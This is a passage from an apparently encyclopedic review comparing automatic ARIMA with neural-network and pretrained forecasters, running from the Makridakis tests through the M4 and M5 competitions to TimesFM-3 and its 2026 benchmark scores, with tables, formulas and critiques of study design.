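Automatic ARIMA beat every network on both measures of forecast error. The LSTM had the highest sMAPE of all 18 methods, although it fitted the past data better than ARIMA did. One would expect this, since estimating extra weights can add to forecast error. Makridakis and colleagues gave the feed-forward network up to five lags, and one more than twice as many hidden units as lags. With five lags, the network had 11 hidden units and 78 weights, estimated from at most about 100 training examples. The ARIMA program used the AIC to limit the number of coefficients,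 while the network trained for up to 500 rounds with no rule for stopping early.

Only the two best networks were tested at longer horizons, so the LSTM has no score beyond one step ahead. The table gives the sMAPE for forecasts up to 18 months ahead from a single starting point.

| Method | 1–6 months | 7–12 months | 13–18 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.96 | 10.53 | 13.19 | 10.89 |
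| Automatic ARIMA | 8.93 | 11.08 | 13.84 | 11.28 |
| Bayesian neural network | 9.39 | 12.08 | 14.80 | 12.09 |
| Feed-forward network | 9.53 | 12.34 | 15.00 | 12.29 |
| Naive, deseasonalised | 10.78 | 12.46 | 15.08 | 12.77 |

ARIMA was more accurate at every range than the feed-forward network with feedback, which used its earlier forecasts as inputs for later ones. By the second six months, the network was barely more accurate than the naive forecast. A single network with 18 outputs did worse, with an average error of 13.49, and 18 separate networks, one for each horizon, averaged 12.77. The separate networks took about 4,000 times as long to compute as a naive forecast, compared with 246 times for the network with feedback and 74 times for ARIMA.

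Despite these multiples, the absolute computing times were short. Makridakis and colleagues reported in 2022 that ARIMA took 44 minutes for all 1,045 series and the feed-forward network took 83 minutes, which is less than five seconds per series. Computing time was therefore a weak argument against the network, except for firms with very large numbers of products.

The same paper, written mainly to test newer deep-learning methods on M3, reports a worse average sMAPE for ARIMA, 11.98 instead of 11.28. This reduces ARIMA's lead over the feed-forward network from 1.01 points to 0.31. At 13 to 18 months the network has the lower sMAPE, 15.00 against 15.36. ARIMA still leads on MASE in all three ranges, with an average of 0.91 against 0.96. The data and the network scores are unchanged, so the likely reason is a difference in how the researchers prepared the data or ran the ARIMA program. ARIMA's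 advantage at longer horizons is therefore less certain than it appears from the 2018 table.

### Was the test fair to networks?

Chatfield had asked whether networks were a breakthrough or a passing fad. Makridakis and colleagues thought their results showed that, for the time being, networks were neither. Many readers thought the test was unfair. Commenters on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog objected that the statistical methods included the best performers from M3, tested again on M3 data. This is a good objection to Theta's score but applies less to ARIMA, which had finished well behind Theta in M3. However, the developers of the newer ARIMA program had also tested it on M3 data.

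The commenters also criticised the network software, parts of which dated from 1995, and the decision to prepare the data in the same way for every learning method. The researchers had compared ten ways of preparing the data for the feed-forward network and applied one of the best to the other learning methods, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage. But the feed-forward network had an unfair advantage, because the researchers compared the ten preparations using its errors in the test months. Even so, its lowest sMAPE was 7.96, higher than ARIMA's 7.19.

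The limits on the inputs are a more serious problem. The feed-forward network could use at most five lags and the LSTM only three. Removing the seasonal pattern first makes the yearly lag less important, but the networks could not model any seasonality left in the data. With three inputs, the LSTM could also make little use of its long memory. To save computing time, the researchers gave it the same design for every series, with six units and therefore roughly 200 or more weights. Its last place on sMAPE is evidence against this small, badly matched design more than against LSTM networks in general.

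Makridakis and colleagues acknowledged that longer series, or series with strong nonlinear patterns, could favour the networks. All the series in their test were monthly, and most came from business and economics. Cerqueira and colleagues' test of sample size the following year indirectly supports the point about length. In their 2022 paper, Makridakis and colleagues defended their choice of methods by saying that no mature deep-learning software for forecasting was publicly available in early 2017.

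Even with newer software, each network would have had little data to learn from. The training parts of the 1,045 series contain more than 65,000 observations, but each network was trained on only the 63 to 108 from its own series. It had to learn from scratch how monthly business data usually behave, whereas statisticians have already built some of that knowledge into the formulas for ARIMA and exponential smoothing.

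### A claim of 85% for LSTM

In the same month as the PLoS ONE paper by Makridakis and his co-authors, Siami Namin and Siami Namin (2018) of Texas Tech University reported nearly the opposite result in *Forecasting Economic and Financial Time Series*. They found that an LSTM's forecast errors were, on average, 84% to 87% lower than ARIMA's. The conference version, *A Comparison of ARIMA and LSTM in Forecasting Time Series* (Siami-Namini, Tavakoli and Siami Namin, 2018), has nearly 800 citations.

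The study covered 12 series, six of stock-market indices and six of economic data. The researchers trained on the first 70% of each series and forecast the rest one step at a time. The table shows some of the root mean squared errors, in the units of each series.

| Series | ARIMA | LSTM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 55.3 | 7.8 | 86% |
| Hang Seng index | 1,307 | 142 | 89% |
| Medical care prices | 0.810 | 0.801 | 1% |
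| Food and drink prices | 0.478 | 0.397 | 17% |
| Housing prices | 0.522 | 0.430 | 18% |
| US money stock | 30.2 | 3.2 | 90% |

The 84% reduction in error for economic data comes from comparing the average ARIMA error with the average LSTM error across series in different units. The money stock, measured in billions of dollars, accounts for 84% of the ARIMA average, so the result mostly reflects that one series. The average of the six individual reductions is 47%.

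The ARIMA model was also a weak benchmark. Siami Namin and Siami Namin used ARIMA(5,1,0), which has no seasonal or moving-average terms, for every series, and so skipped the identification step of the Box-Jenkins method. They acknowledged that this model might not be the best choice. They also did not include a naive forecast.

However, a weak ARIMA model cannot explain the stock-market results. Reducing the S&P 500 error from 55.3 to 7.8 removes 98% of ARIMA's squared error. If monthly stock prices are close to a random walk, no model can remove most of that error using past prices alone.

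The network's training makes the gain even harder to explain. The researchers trained the four-unit network with only one pass through the data. When they tried up to 100 passes, the additional training had no consistent effect on the error. If the network had learned a pattern strong enough to predict stock prices, more training should normally have reduced the error, at least up to a point.

The procedure printed in the paper suggests another explanation. In the test loop, the network receives as input the same observation it is supposed to forecast. The printed version omits several steps, including the transformation of the data, so the actual program may not have had this fault. Even so, the results are not reliable evidence that LSTM networks forecast better than ARIMA models.

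On other stock-market data, *ARIMA vs LSTM on NASDAQ stock exchange data* (2022) reports that ARIMA was about 3.4 times as accurate as LSTM over 30 days and 2.1 times as accurate over nine months. A gap this large is also suspicious. Competent forecasts of a near-random walk stay close to the latest price, so two competent models should have similar errors. It is more likely that the worse model was badly built or that the better one had access to the outcomes it was predicting.

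## One network trained on many series, 2018 to 2023

Most of the networks described so far were local models, each fitted to one series. A global model has a single set of coefficients fitted to many series together, but it still forecasts each series from that series' own past.

Pooling many series greatly reduces the error that comes from estimating a network's weights. Estimating k weights from n examples adds about σ²·k/n to the squared forecast error, where σ² is the noise variance. In the 2018 test on 1,045 monthly M3 series, a local network had 78 weights and about 100 examples, so estimation added about 78% of the noise variance. The 1,045 series together provide about 60,000 examples. If they all follow the same rule, estimating the same 78 weights from the pooled examples adds 0.13%, and estimating 5,000 weights adds about 8%.

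Pooling also adds error, because real series do not all follow the same rule. Suppose half the series are first-order autoregressions with φ1 = 0.8 and half have φ1 = 0.2, all scaled to the same variance. A pooled model with one lag would estimate φ1 as 0.5. This would increase the squared forecast error by 25% of the noise variance in the first group and 9% in the second. A local model, fitted to a single series of 100 observations, would add about 1%.

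A pooled model with more lags can avoid most of this loss, because a long stretch of past values shows whether a series is steady or erratic. The model can then put more weight on the latest value when the series looks steady. This makes the pooled model nonlinear even though every series in the example is linear.

### Why the series need not be alike

Forecasters had usually reserved global models for related series, such as the sales of similar products. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, proved that a global model can match local ones on any set of series. A local method forecasts each series from its own history and always gives the same forecast for the same history. Applied to 1,000 different series, it pairs each history with one forecast. A single function can reproduce all 1,000 pairs, and that function is a global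 model that makes the same forecasts as the local method.

The proof does not apply to regression in general. If temperature is the only input, one function cannot predict both ice-cream sales and umbrella sales, because it would have to give two different answers for the same temperature. The proof also assumes that the global model receives the whole history. If it receives only the last 12 values, it gives the same forecast for any two series that share those values, even if their earlier histories differ. Global models therefore need more lags than local ones.

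Like the universal approximation theorem, this result guarantees that a good function exists but not that a computer will find it. Montero-Manso and Hyndman therefore also compared the risk of overfitting. Suppose there are K independent series, each with N effectively independent observations, and errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the forecaster chooses among A possible functions for the whole set, then with probability at least 1 − δ

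error on new data < error on past data + √[(ln A + ln(2/δ)) / (2NK)].

A local method that chooses one of three formulas for each of 1,000 series has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. With N = 100 and δ = 0.05, the last term of its bound is 0.074. The same term is 0.005 for a global method that chooses one of three formulas for all the series. The global method could choose among 3¹⁰⁰⁰ functions before that term rose to 0.074, so it can be far more complex than any single local model.

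A better worst-case bound does not guarantee a better forecast, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman call the comparison a heuristic. The assumption that the series are independent is also doubtful for business data, because one recession can affect thousands of series at once.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested a single linear autoregression with 25 lags on the 617 monthly series of the 1982 M-Competition. It forecast better than automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta. It used 25 coefficients for the whole set, while automatic ARIMA needed about 1,600. The error fell by almost 30% when the 13th lag was added. Montero-Manso and Hyndman attribute such jumps to overfitting of seasonal patterns at lag 12, but there may be a simpler reason. A forecast that adds last year's change to last month's figure, as in the airline model, requires lags 1, 12 and 13. They measured the test error for every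 possible number of lags, whereas a forecaster would have had to choose one in advance.

They also divided the monthly series of a later competition, M4, into ten groups at random and fitted a separate linear model to each group. The ten models forecast better than both a single linear model for the whole set and the local methods. The series in a random group are no more alike than those in the full set, so similarity cannot explain the gain. The single linear model was probably too simple for so many series.

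Pooling series did not always improve forecasts. On the monthly M3 series, the global linear model was much less accurate than the local methods, and a global network was slightly less accurate.

### M4 and its score

M4 was the first M-Competition in which global models took the top places. The contest ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) reports that the organisers drew 100,000 series at random from a database of 900,000, mainly from economics, finance, demographics and industry.

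| Frequency | Series | Shortest record | Forecasts per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 13 | 6 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 16 | 8 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 42 | 18 |
| Weekly | 359 | 80 | 13 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 93 | 14 |
| Hourly | 414 | 700 | 48 |

The official score was the overall weighted average, or OWA. It compares a method's sMAPE and MASE with those of a naive forecast on deseasonalised data:

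OWA = ½ · (sMAPE / naive sMAPE + MASE / naive MASE).

If a method has an sMAPE of 12 and a MASE of 1.6, and the naive forecast has 14 and 2.0, the ratios are 0.857 and 0.800, which average to an OWA of 0.829. The naive forecast scores 1. The organisers also set a harder benchmark, the simple average of three exponential smoothing methods (single, Holt's and damped-trend).

The next table combines scores listed in *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) with benchmark scores calculated from the percentage leads reported by Agathangelou and colleagues.

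| Entry | Type | sMAPE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl (1st) | Network with exponential smoothing | 11.374 | 0.821 |
| Montero-Manso and co-authors (2nd) | Combination weighted by boosted trees | 11.720 | 0.838 |
| ProLogistica Soft (3rd) | Combination of statistical methods | 11.845 | 0.841 |
| Legaki and Koutsouri (8th) | Best purely statistical method | 11.986 | 0.861 |
| Average of three smoothing methods | Benchmark | 12.55 | 0.898 |
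| Trotta (23rd) | Best pure machine learning | 12.894 | 0.915 |

The organisers' first report, *The M4 Competition* (2018), called the winning hybrid the biggest surprise and put its sMAPE close to 10% below the benchmark's (9.4%). On the official score, the hybrid was 8.6% below the benchmark. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical approaches. The runner-up combined eight methods, using a machine-learning program to set their weights from the features of each series. Foster and his co-authors had used the same idea successfully in 1992.

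The six pure machine-learning entries in the M4 competition ranked 23rd, 37th, 38th, 48th, 54th and 57th out of 60. None beat the benchmark, and only one beat the naive forecast. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua report in *M4 Forecasting Competition* (2018) that pure networks and other machine-learning methods did worse than ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which did worse than combinations of such methods. Several of the leading entries used ARIMA models as components.

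Montero-Manso and Hyndman later compared one-step-ahead forecasts from automatic ARIMA and global models on all 100,000 series. Their global models used only 12 lags because the shortest series had too few observations for more.

| Method | Fitted to | MASE, one step |
|---|---|---|
| Network with added features | All series | 0.7596 |
| Automatic ARIMA | Each series | 0.7618 |
| Network | All series of one frequency | 0.7632 |
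| Exponential smoothing | Each series | 0.7644 |
| Theta | Each series | 0.7745 |
| Network | All series | 0.8149 |
| Linear autoregression | All series | 0.9279 |

The network beat ARIMA by 0.3% with the added features, which included the frequency of the series, and lost by 7% without them. Training on 100,000 series was not enough for a plain network to beat ARIMA one step ahead.

### How the winning hybrid works

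Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, had already tried neural networks on the M3 data, where they did worse than Smyl's own extensions of exponential smoothing in every category. Smyl and colleagues found that networks trained on many series tend to average their responses too much, so that the forecasts are not specific enough to each series. The M4 entry therefore gave each series some coefficients of its own. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes the method, which for a monthly series has six steps:

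1. Smooth the series with two formulas, one for the level l and one for the seasonal factor s:

 l(t) = α·x(t)/s(t) + (1 − α)·l(t−1)

 s(t+12) = β·x(t)/l(t) + (1 − β)·s(t).

2. Take a window of at least the last 12 values. Divide each by its seasonal factor and by the latest level, then take logarithms. A value exactly on the level becomes 0.
3. Give these numbers to a recurrent network, together with the category of the series, such as finance or industry. The network returns 18 numbers, N(1) to N(18), one for each month ahead.
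4. Convert them back into forecasts on the original scale: F(t+h) = l(t)·s(t+h)·exp(N(h)).
5. Compute the errors and use gradient descent to adjust the network's weights, which all the series share. In the same step, adjust α, β and the 12 starting seasonal factors, which belong to this series alone.
6. Repeat the whole training several times from different random weights and average the forecasts.

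If the level is 200, the seasonal factor three months ahead is 0.9 and the network returns 0.05, the forecast is 200 × 0.9 × 1.051, or 189. If the network always returned 0, the method would be single exponential smoothing with seasonal factors. The network replaces only the trend, which Holt's and Winters's methods extend in a straight line.

Smyl's hybrid fits the smoothing formulas and the network together, whereas Zhang's finishes the ARIMA model before training the network on the residuals. Smyl considered separate deseasonalisation adequate but not ideal, partly because its seasonal estimates are likely to be worst near the end of the series, where they matter most for the forecast. Joint fitting instead adjusts the seasonal factors to reduce forecast errors. Each monthly series has 14 coefficients of its own, or 672,000 across the 48,000 series, so the method is far from purely global.

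The recurrent network was an LSTM variant in which some layers took their memory from 3, 6 or 12 months earlier instead of the previous month. Ordinary LSTM layers did slightly worse in Smyl's trials. A penalty on abrupt changes in the growth of the level mattered more than the choice of layer. Without the penalty, the network fitted leftover seasonal variation instead of the trend, and Smyl thought the entry might not have won.

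Smyl chose these settings through reasoning, intuition and tests on withheld parts of the known data. The win therefore also depended on expert judgement, as Wan's had at Santa Fe. The hybrid forecast less well on daily and weekly series. Smyl had paid less attention to them because three larger groups made up 95% of the data. Later work confirmed this weakness, which largely disappeared once the smoothing coefficients were allowed to change faster during training.

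### N-BEATS, a network without smoothing formulas

The M4 organisers concluded that forecasters should pursue hybrids and combinations. Oreshkin and colleagues disputed this with N-BEATS, a deep network whose general version contains no formula for trend or season. It is a feed-forward network of 30 blocks in a row, each with four layers of units that pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero.

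A block receives a window of past values, between two and seven times as long as the forecast horizon. It returns a forecast and a "backcast", its reconstruction of the window it received. The next block works on what the reconstruction missed:

input to block 2 = input to block 1 − backcast of block 1

final forecast = sum of the forecasts of all blocks.

One block might model most of a rising trend, and the next block the seasonal swings. The general version does not enforce this division, and plots of the partial forecasts show no clear one. A second version restricts some blocks to smooth polynomial curves and others to repeating waves, so a forecaster can see the trend and the seasonal pattern separately.

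The general version scored an OWA of 0.797 on M4 and the restricted version 0.798. Combined, they scored 0.795, about 3% better than Smyl's hybrid and 8% better than the best purely statistical entry. So a network with enough series to learn from could do without smoothing formulas. The same design had an sMAPE of 12.37 on M3, compared with 13.01 for Theta in the same table, so the result did not depend on having 100,000 series.

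Smyl submitted forecasts before the outcomes were known, while Oreshkin and colleagues worked after the organisers had published them. They properly tuned the network on the last part of the training data, but they could still see how each finished design scored. They also used the median forecast of 180 networks, trained with three error measures, six window lengths and different random starts. Each network took 30 minutes to 2 hours to train on a graphics processor, so training all 180 in sequence would take 90 to 360 hours.

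Global models may have had a further advantage in M4. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, point out that the series cover different, unknown periods, so some end later than others. A global model could learn how a recession ended from one series and use this to forecast another that stops midway through the same recession. A forecaster working in real time would not have the later data. The advantage may have been small, because the organisers had removed the dates, which makes such matches harder to learn.

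### Boosted trees in M5

The next competition, M5, took place in 2020 and used 30,490 daily series of unit sales by product and store in three American states. According to *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021), contestants forecast sales 28 days ahead and could also use prices, holidays and special events. Most of the series had many days without sales.

Gradient-boosted decision trees performed best. A decision tree splits the data by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the price is below $3 and whether tomorrow is a Saturday, and gives one forecast for each final group. Boosting fits a small tree, fits another to the remaining errors, and repeats this, adding up the outputs of hundreds of trees. Boosted trees can be global and nonlinear, like the networks in M4, but they are not neural networks. Bojer and Meldgaard had found that boosted trees and neural networks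 did well in six earlier retail, restaurant and web-traffic contests.

The defeat of ARIMA and exponential smoothing in M5 was therefore only partly a victory for networks. M5 also tested how well methods used information beyond past values. Montero-Manso and Hyndman note that boosted trees do especially well with such external information. A method given next week's price cut as an input has an advantage over an ARIMA model without it.

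### Deep networks on the M3 series

In a study completed in 2022 and published in a 2023 journal issue, Makridakis and colleagues returned to the M3 data with global networks. They used four designs from GluonTS, a software package developed by Amazon: DeepAR, which is a recurrent network; a feed-forward network with up to three hidden layers; the Transformer, originally a language model, which weights past values by their relevance; and WaveNet, which was built to generate audio. They trained 50 networks of each design and took the median forecast for each design and for all 200 networks together.

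The next table gives the sMAPE on the 1,045 long monthly series, with the computing time for the whole set.

| Method | 1 month | 1–6 months | 7–12 months | 13–18 months | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 8.02 | 9.55 | 11.03 | 15.36 | 11.98 | 44 |
| Exponential smoothing | 8.24 | 9.09 | 10.68 | 13.72 | 11.17 | 34 |
| Median of these two | 7.91 | 8.93 | 10.31 | 13.66 | 10.97 | 78 |
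| Feed-forward, local | 7.98 | 9.53 | 12.34 | 15.00 | 12.29 | 83 |
| Feed-forward, global | 10.35 | 10.09 | 10.75 | 13.69 | 11.51 | 1,370 |
| DeepAR, global | 8.05 | 9.23 | 10.91 | 13.60 | 11.25 | 9,064 |
| All 200 deep networks | 8.55 | 8.83 | 9.90 | 12.50 | 10.41 | 20,680 |

The 200 networks combined had the lowest average error, 13% below ARIMA's and 5% below that of the statistical pair. If ARIMA's error were 11.28, the lower figure from the 2018 test, the networks' lead over it would be 8%. No single deep-learning design beat exponential smoothing on average, so combining different designs produced much of the gain.

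The global feed-forward network's average error was 6% lower than the local network's, but the global network was less accurate in the first six months. It was also tuned more thoroughly and had a different training goal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling.

The deep networks were less accurate than ARIMA and exponential smoothing one month ahead but more accurate 18 months ahead. Makridakis and colleagues think this is because the statistical models' coefficients minimise one-step errors, whereas the networks were trained on the whole 18 months. To test this, they fitted Holt's smoothing both ways. The version fitted to 18-month errors was less accurate at short horizons and more accurate at long ones. Part of the networks' long-range advantage may therefore come from how they are fitted, and forecasters can fit a statistical model the same way.

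The next table gives the average sMAPE on all 3,003 series.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 deep networks | 15.29 | 8.79 | 13.07 | 4.32 | 12.27 |
| N-BEATS | 15.93 | 8.84 | 13.11 | 4.24 | 12.37 |
| DeepAR | 15.42 | 9.00 | 13.64 | 4.13 | 12.71 |
| Median of ARIMA and smoothing | 16.49 | 9.50 | 13.83 | 4.37 | 13.04 |
| Theta | 16.97 | 8.96 | 13.89 | 4.41 | 13.05 |
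| Automatic ARIMA | 17.10 | 10.01 | 14.90 | 4.51 | 13.94 |
| WaveNet | 18.36 | 13.62 | 13.84 | 5.53 | 13.96 |
| Global linear regression | 16.72 | 17.52 | 17.57 | 4.78 | 16.99 |

The deep ensemble's error was 12% lower than ARIMA's. Makridakis and colleagues say in their abstract that deep ensembles did especially well on monthly series and long-term forecasts. The figures clearly support the claim about long-term forecasts, since the ensemble's lead over the statistical pair grew from zero at one step ahead to 10% at eighteen. The support is weaker for monthly series, where the lead over the same pair was 5.5%, compared with 7.3% on yearly and 7.5% on quarterly series. The lead over ARIMA alone was largest on monthly series, but only by a small margin.

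The results were similar in a second test that added forecasts from an earlier starting point in each series. The deep ensemble scored 12.60, the statistical pair 13.50 and ARIMA 14.21, so the ensemble's lead is unlikely to depend on one lucky test period.

The global linear regression did worse than a naive forecast, which scored 15.46, although Montero-Manso and Hyndman had succeeded with a similar model on the 1982 data. Their model used 25 lags for monthly series, while this regression used 18, and they divided each series by its average seasonal change before pooling. If this regression was fitted to unscaled data, the series with the largest values would have dominated the fit, which could explain why its errors on quarterly data were so large.

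Training the deep ensemble and forecasting the 1,045 series took 20,680 minutes, or about 14 days, compared with 78 minutes for the statistical pair. The search for good settings took another 7,289 hours, or about 300 days of computing. An ensemble of about 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as one of 200, with about a third of the training time. For a firm that has to retrain its models every month, a 5% lower error may still not be worth the computing time.

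### A dispute over labels

The M4 organisers sorted the entries into statistical methods, machine-learning methods, combinations and hybrids. In *On the classification of ML and statistical forecasting methods* (2019), Januschowski, Callot and colleagues objected that the distinction between statistical and machine-learning methods does not reflect fundamental differences and is "probably of a tribal nature". They argued that this distinction makes it harder to see which methods suit which tasks.

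They proposed classifying methods by their characteristics instead. One distinction is between local and global models. Another is whether the forecaster specifies the structure of the series, such as its trend and seasonality, or the model learns it from the data. The table applies both distinctions to some of the methods discussed here.

| Method | Usual label | Fitted to | Trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|
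| ARIMA | Statistical | One series | Prescribed by the formula |
| Early feed-forward network | Machine learning | One series | Learned, often after adjustment |
| Pooled linear autoregression | Statistical | Many series | Learned |
| Smyl's hybrid | Hybrid | Both | Season prescribed, trend learned |
| N-BEATS, general version | Machine learning | Many series | Learned |

Researchers apply the labels "statistical" and "machine learning" inconsistently. Cerqueira and colleagues counted a penalised linear autoregression as machine learning, while Makridakis and colleagues counted a pooled linear regression as statistical. The six pure machine-learning entries in M4 did badly, but N-BEATS, which is also pure machine learning, beat every M4 entry a year later, so the six could not have failed because they were machine learning.

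When a global network beats a local ARIMA model, its lead could come from being nonlinear or from learning from other series. Comparing the network with a pooled linear model helps to separate the two. In Montero-Manso and Hyndman's test on all the M4 series, a plain pooled network had a 12% lower MASE than a pooled linear model with the same 12 lags, so nonlinearity helped once the series were pooled. The individual series may still have been linear, because a pooled model also needs nonlinearity to treat steady and erratic series differently.

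## Pretrained forecasters and the public benchmarks, 2023 to 2026

The global networks of the M4 period learned from the same collection of series that they later forecast. In 2023, developers began releasing pretrained forecasters, which are global models trained once on a very large number of series. The user supplies the past values of a new series and receives a forecast without fitting anything. TimeGPT and Lag-Llama appeared in 2023, and TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai followed in 2024. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, counted 22 such models at the main machine-learning venues.

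### How TimesFM-3 makes a forecast

Google Research released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, describe its design, and Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, add details from the released files. For a single series, the model works in five steps:

1. Normalise the series, in essence by subtracting its average and dividing by its typical spread. If the series has a strong trend, the model removes a straight line as well.
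2. Cut the series into patches of 32 consecutive values. Ten years of monthly data fill four patches, one of them only partly. The network turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers.
3. Add blank patches for the months to be forecast.
4. Pass all the patches through a transformer with 20 layers and about 330 million coefficients.
5. Read off nine quantiles for each future month, and undo the normalisation.

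The fourth step relies on attention, which sets how much each patch draws on the others. From each patch i, a layer computes three lists of numbers: a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). The weight that patch i gives to patch j is

w(i,j) = exp[q(i)·k(j)/√m] ÷ the sum of the same expression over all available patches,

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up, and m is the length of the lists. The layer then updates patch i with the weighted sum of the values v(j). If four patches have scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 inside the exponential, their weights are 0.71 and three times 0.10. A patch can draw only on itself and earlier patches of its own series.

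An autoregression gives lag 12 the same coefficient in every month. A transformer computes its weights from the input data, so they can differ between a seasonal series and an erratic one, although the 330 million coefficients used to compute them stay fixed. TimesFM-3 also has attention layers across series, which let it use related series or known future events such as planned promotions.

The quantiles describe the uncertainty. The outcome should exceed the 90% quantile one time in ten. The median serves as the point forecast, and the 10% and 90% quantiles enclose an 80% interval, the widest that TimesFM-3 provides. According to *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), developers usually train such models on the pinball loss. For an outcome x and a forecast F of quantile τ, it is

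τ·(x − F) if x is above F, and (1 − τ)·(F − x) if x is below F.

With τ = 0.9, an outcome 10 units above the forecast gives a loss of 9, and an outcome 10 units below gives a loss of 1. The average loss is lowest when a tenth of the outcomes lie above the forecast. Faraway and Chatfield had objected that networks had no obvious way to calculate a range of likely outcomes, and training them on this loss provides one.

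Google trained TimesFM-3 on more than a trillion values from Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, artificial series, and a public collection of about 230 billion values that accompanies the GIFT-Eval benchmark. If the examples were independent and all followed one rule, estimating 330 million coefficients from a trillion values would add only 0.03% of the noise variance to the squared error, by the formula σ²·k/n.

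### What automatic ARIMA estimates for each series

Automatic ARIMA fits each series from scratch. The version in StatsForecast, the software that Ebrahim and El-Kotory used, first tests how often to difference the series. It then chooses the numbers of ordinary and seasonal terms with a stepwise search, which tries only some of the 96 combinations that have at most five terms in total. It estimates the coefficients of each candidate and keeps the model with the lowest corrected AIC. The user must supply the length of the season, which TimesFM-3 does not require.

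A pretrained forecaster still has to learn something from the new series. To forecast a first-order autoregression, it needs the latest value and the coefficient φ1, and one value says very little about φ1. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, suggest that a model trained on the series stores such a rule in its weights, while a pretrained model works the rule out from the history each time it forecasts. In their simplified mathematical version, prior knowledge acts like extra observations. If it is worth n₀ observations and the series has n, the variance of the estimated coefficient is proportional to

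1/(n₀ + n) instead of 1/n.

With n₀ = 24, prior knowledge halves the variance for a series of 24 months but lowers it by only 9% for one of 240 months. By this reasoning, pretraining should help most on short series, if they resemble the training data. Otherwise, the prior knowledge biases the estimate.

Pretraining has also reversed the old difference in speed between ARIMA and neural networks. Ebrahim and El-Kotory timed the methods on 200 seasonal series of 96 values. Automatic ARIMA took 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, exponential smoothing 0.11 seconds and the seasonal naive forecast 0.003 seconds. TimesFM-3 took 0.025 seconds on a consumer graphics card and 0.047 seconds on a processor running 12 threads. Even multiplied by 12 to allow for the threads, its processor time is only about a quarter of ARIMA's. Exponential smoothing still needs little computing time on any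 hardware, but ARIMA no longer has the speed advantage it had over the deep ensembles of 2022, because the developer now does the training.

Licence terms can rule out a model however accurate it is. Google allows only non-commercial use of TimesFM-3's weights and requires a separate licence for commercial or production work. Firms can use the previous version, TimesFM-2.5, and Amazon's Chronos-2 commercially under the Apache 2.0 licence. ARIMA is a published formula that anyone may program.

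### The rivals and their scores

Chronos-2 is a transformer that, like TimesFM-3, can use related series and known future events. Toto 2.0, from the monitoring company Datadog, comes in five sizes, from 4 million to 2.5 billion coefficients. Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 has 11 million. TiRex, from the Austrian company NXAI, is an extended form of the LSTM rather than a transformer.

Developers compare these models mainly on two public benchmarks. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) has 97 tasks built from 23 datasets, with data recorded at intervals from seconds to years. Each task combines a dataset, a frequency and a horizon. For each one, the benchmark divides the model's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast, which gives a ratio r. The final score is the geometric mean,

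(r1 · r2 · … · r97)^(1/97).

A model that halves the error on one task and doubles it on another scores 1 across the two, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.25. GIFT-Eval computes this score once for MASE and once for an approximate continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The approximation adds up the pinball losses of the nine quantiles, so it measures accuracy across the whole range of outcomes.

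The second benchmark, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), has 100 tasks, 42 of which supply additional information such as weather or promotions. To compute the skill score, each task's scaled pinball loss is divided by the seasonal naive forecast's loss. The score is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios, written as a percentage, so a skill of 48.7% means that the model's loss was typically 51.3% of the seasonal naive forecast's. The win rate is the share of task-opponent pairings in which the model had the lower loss, so it can change when a new model is added.

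Meyer, Sole and colleagues published the following scores in *t0* on 22 September 2026. They work for a competing developer, so they had no reason to favor Google's model. Their best model, t0-beta, came third on each benchmark.

| Model | Coefficients | GIFT-Eval CRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | fev-bench skill | fev-bench win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.456 | 0.667 | 48.7% | 86.8% |
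| Toto 2.0, largest version | 2.45 billion | 0.476 | 0.696 | 44.4% | 77.5% |
| TiRex-2 | 82.5 million | 0.478 | 0.697 | 45.5% | 77.7% |
| Chronos-2 | 119 million | 0.485 | 0.698 | 47.3% | 81.2% |
| TiRex | 35 million | 0.489 | 0.716 | 42.6% | 69.8% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 11.4 million | 0.516 | 0.728 | 39.3% | 51.6% |
| Seasonal naive | none | 1 | 1 | 0% | 12.9% |

TimesFM-3 leads narrowly on every measure. A different report from September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), also ranks it first among 29 methods on fev-bench. The report's own model came sixth, although it is a general model for tabular data that its developers had not tuned for time series. In October, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divided the evaluation into eight categories and found that TimesFM-3 ranked first in at least five of them on every set of tasks.

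These averages are weak evidence about the kind of data forecasters had argued over since 1990. GIFT-Eval weights its 97 tasks equally, and only one is quarterly and one yearly. Most of the others use more frequent measurements, which usually provide longer records, and Cerqueira and colleagues had found that flexible methods benefit from long records. On fev-bench, part of the skill comes from information about other variables. When Meyer, Sole and colleagues gave their smaller model the known future values of these variables on 30 tasks, its skill rose from 36.7% to 43.0%. An ARIMA model can also use such information if an analyst adds it as a regression term.

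### Where ARIMA stands on the benchmarks

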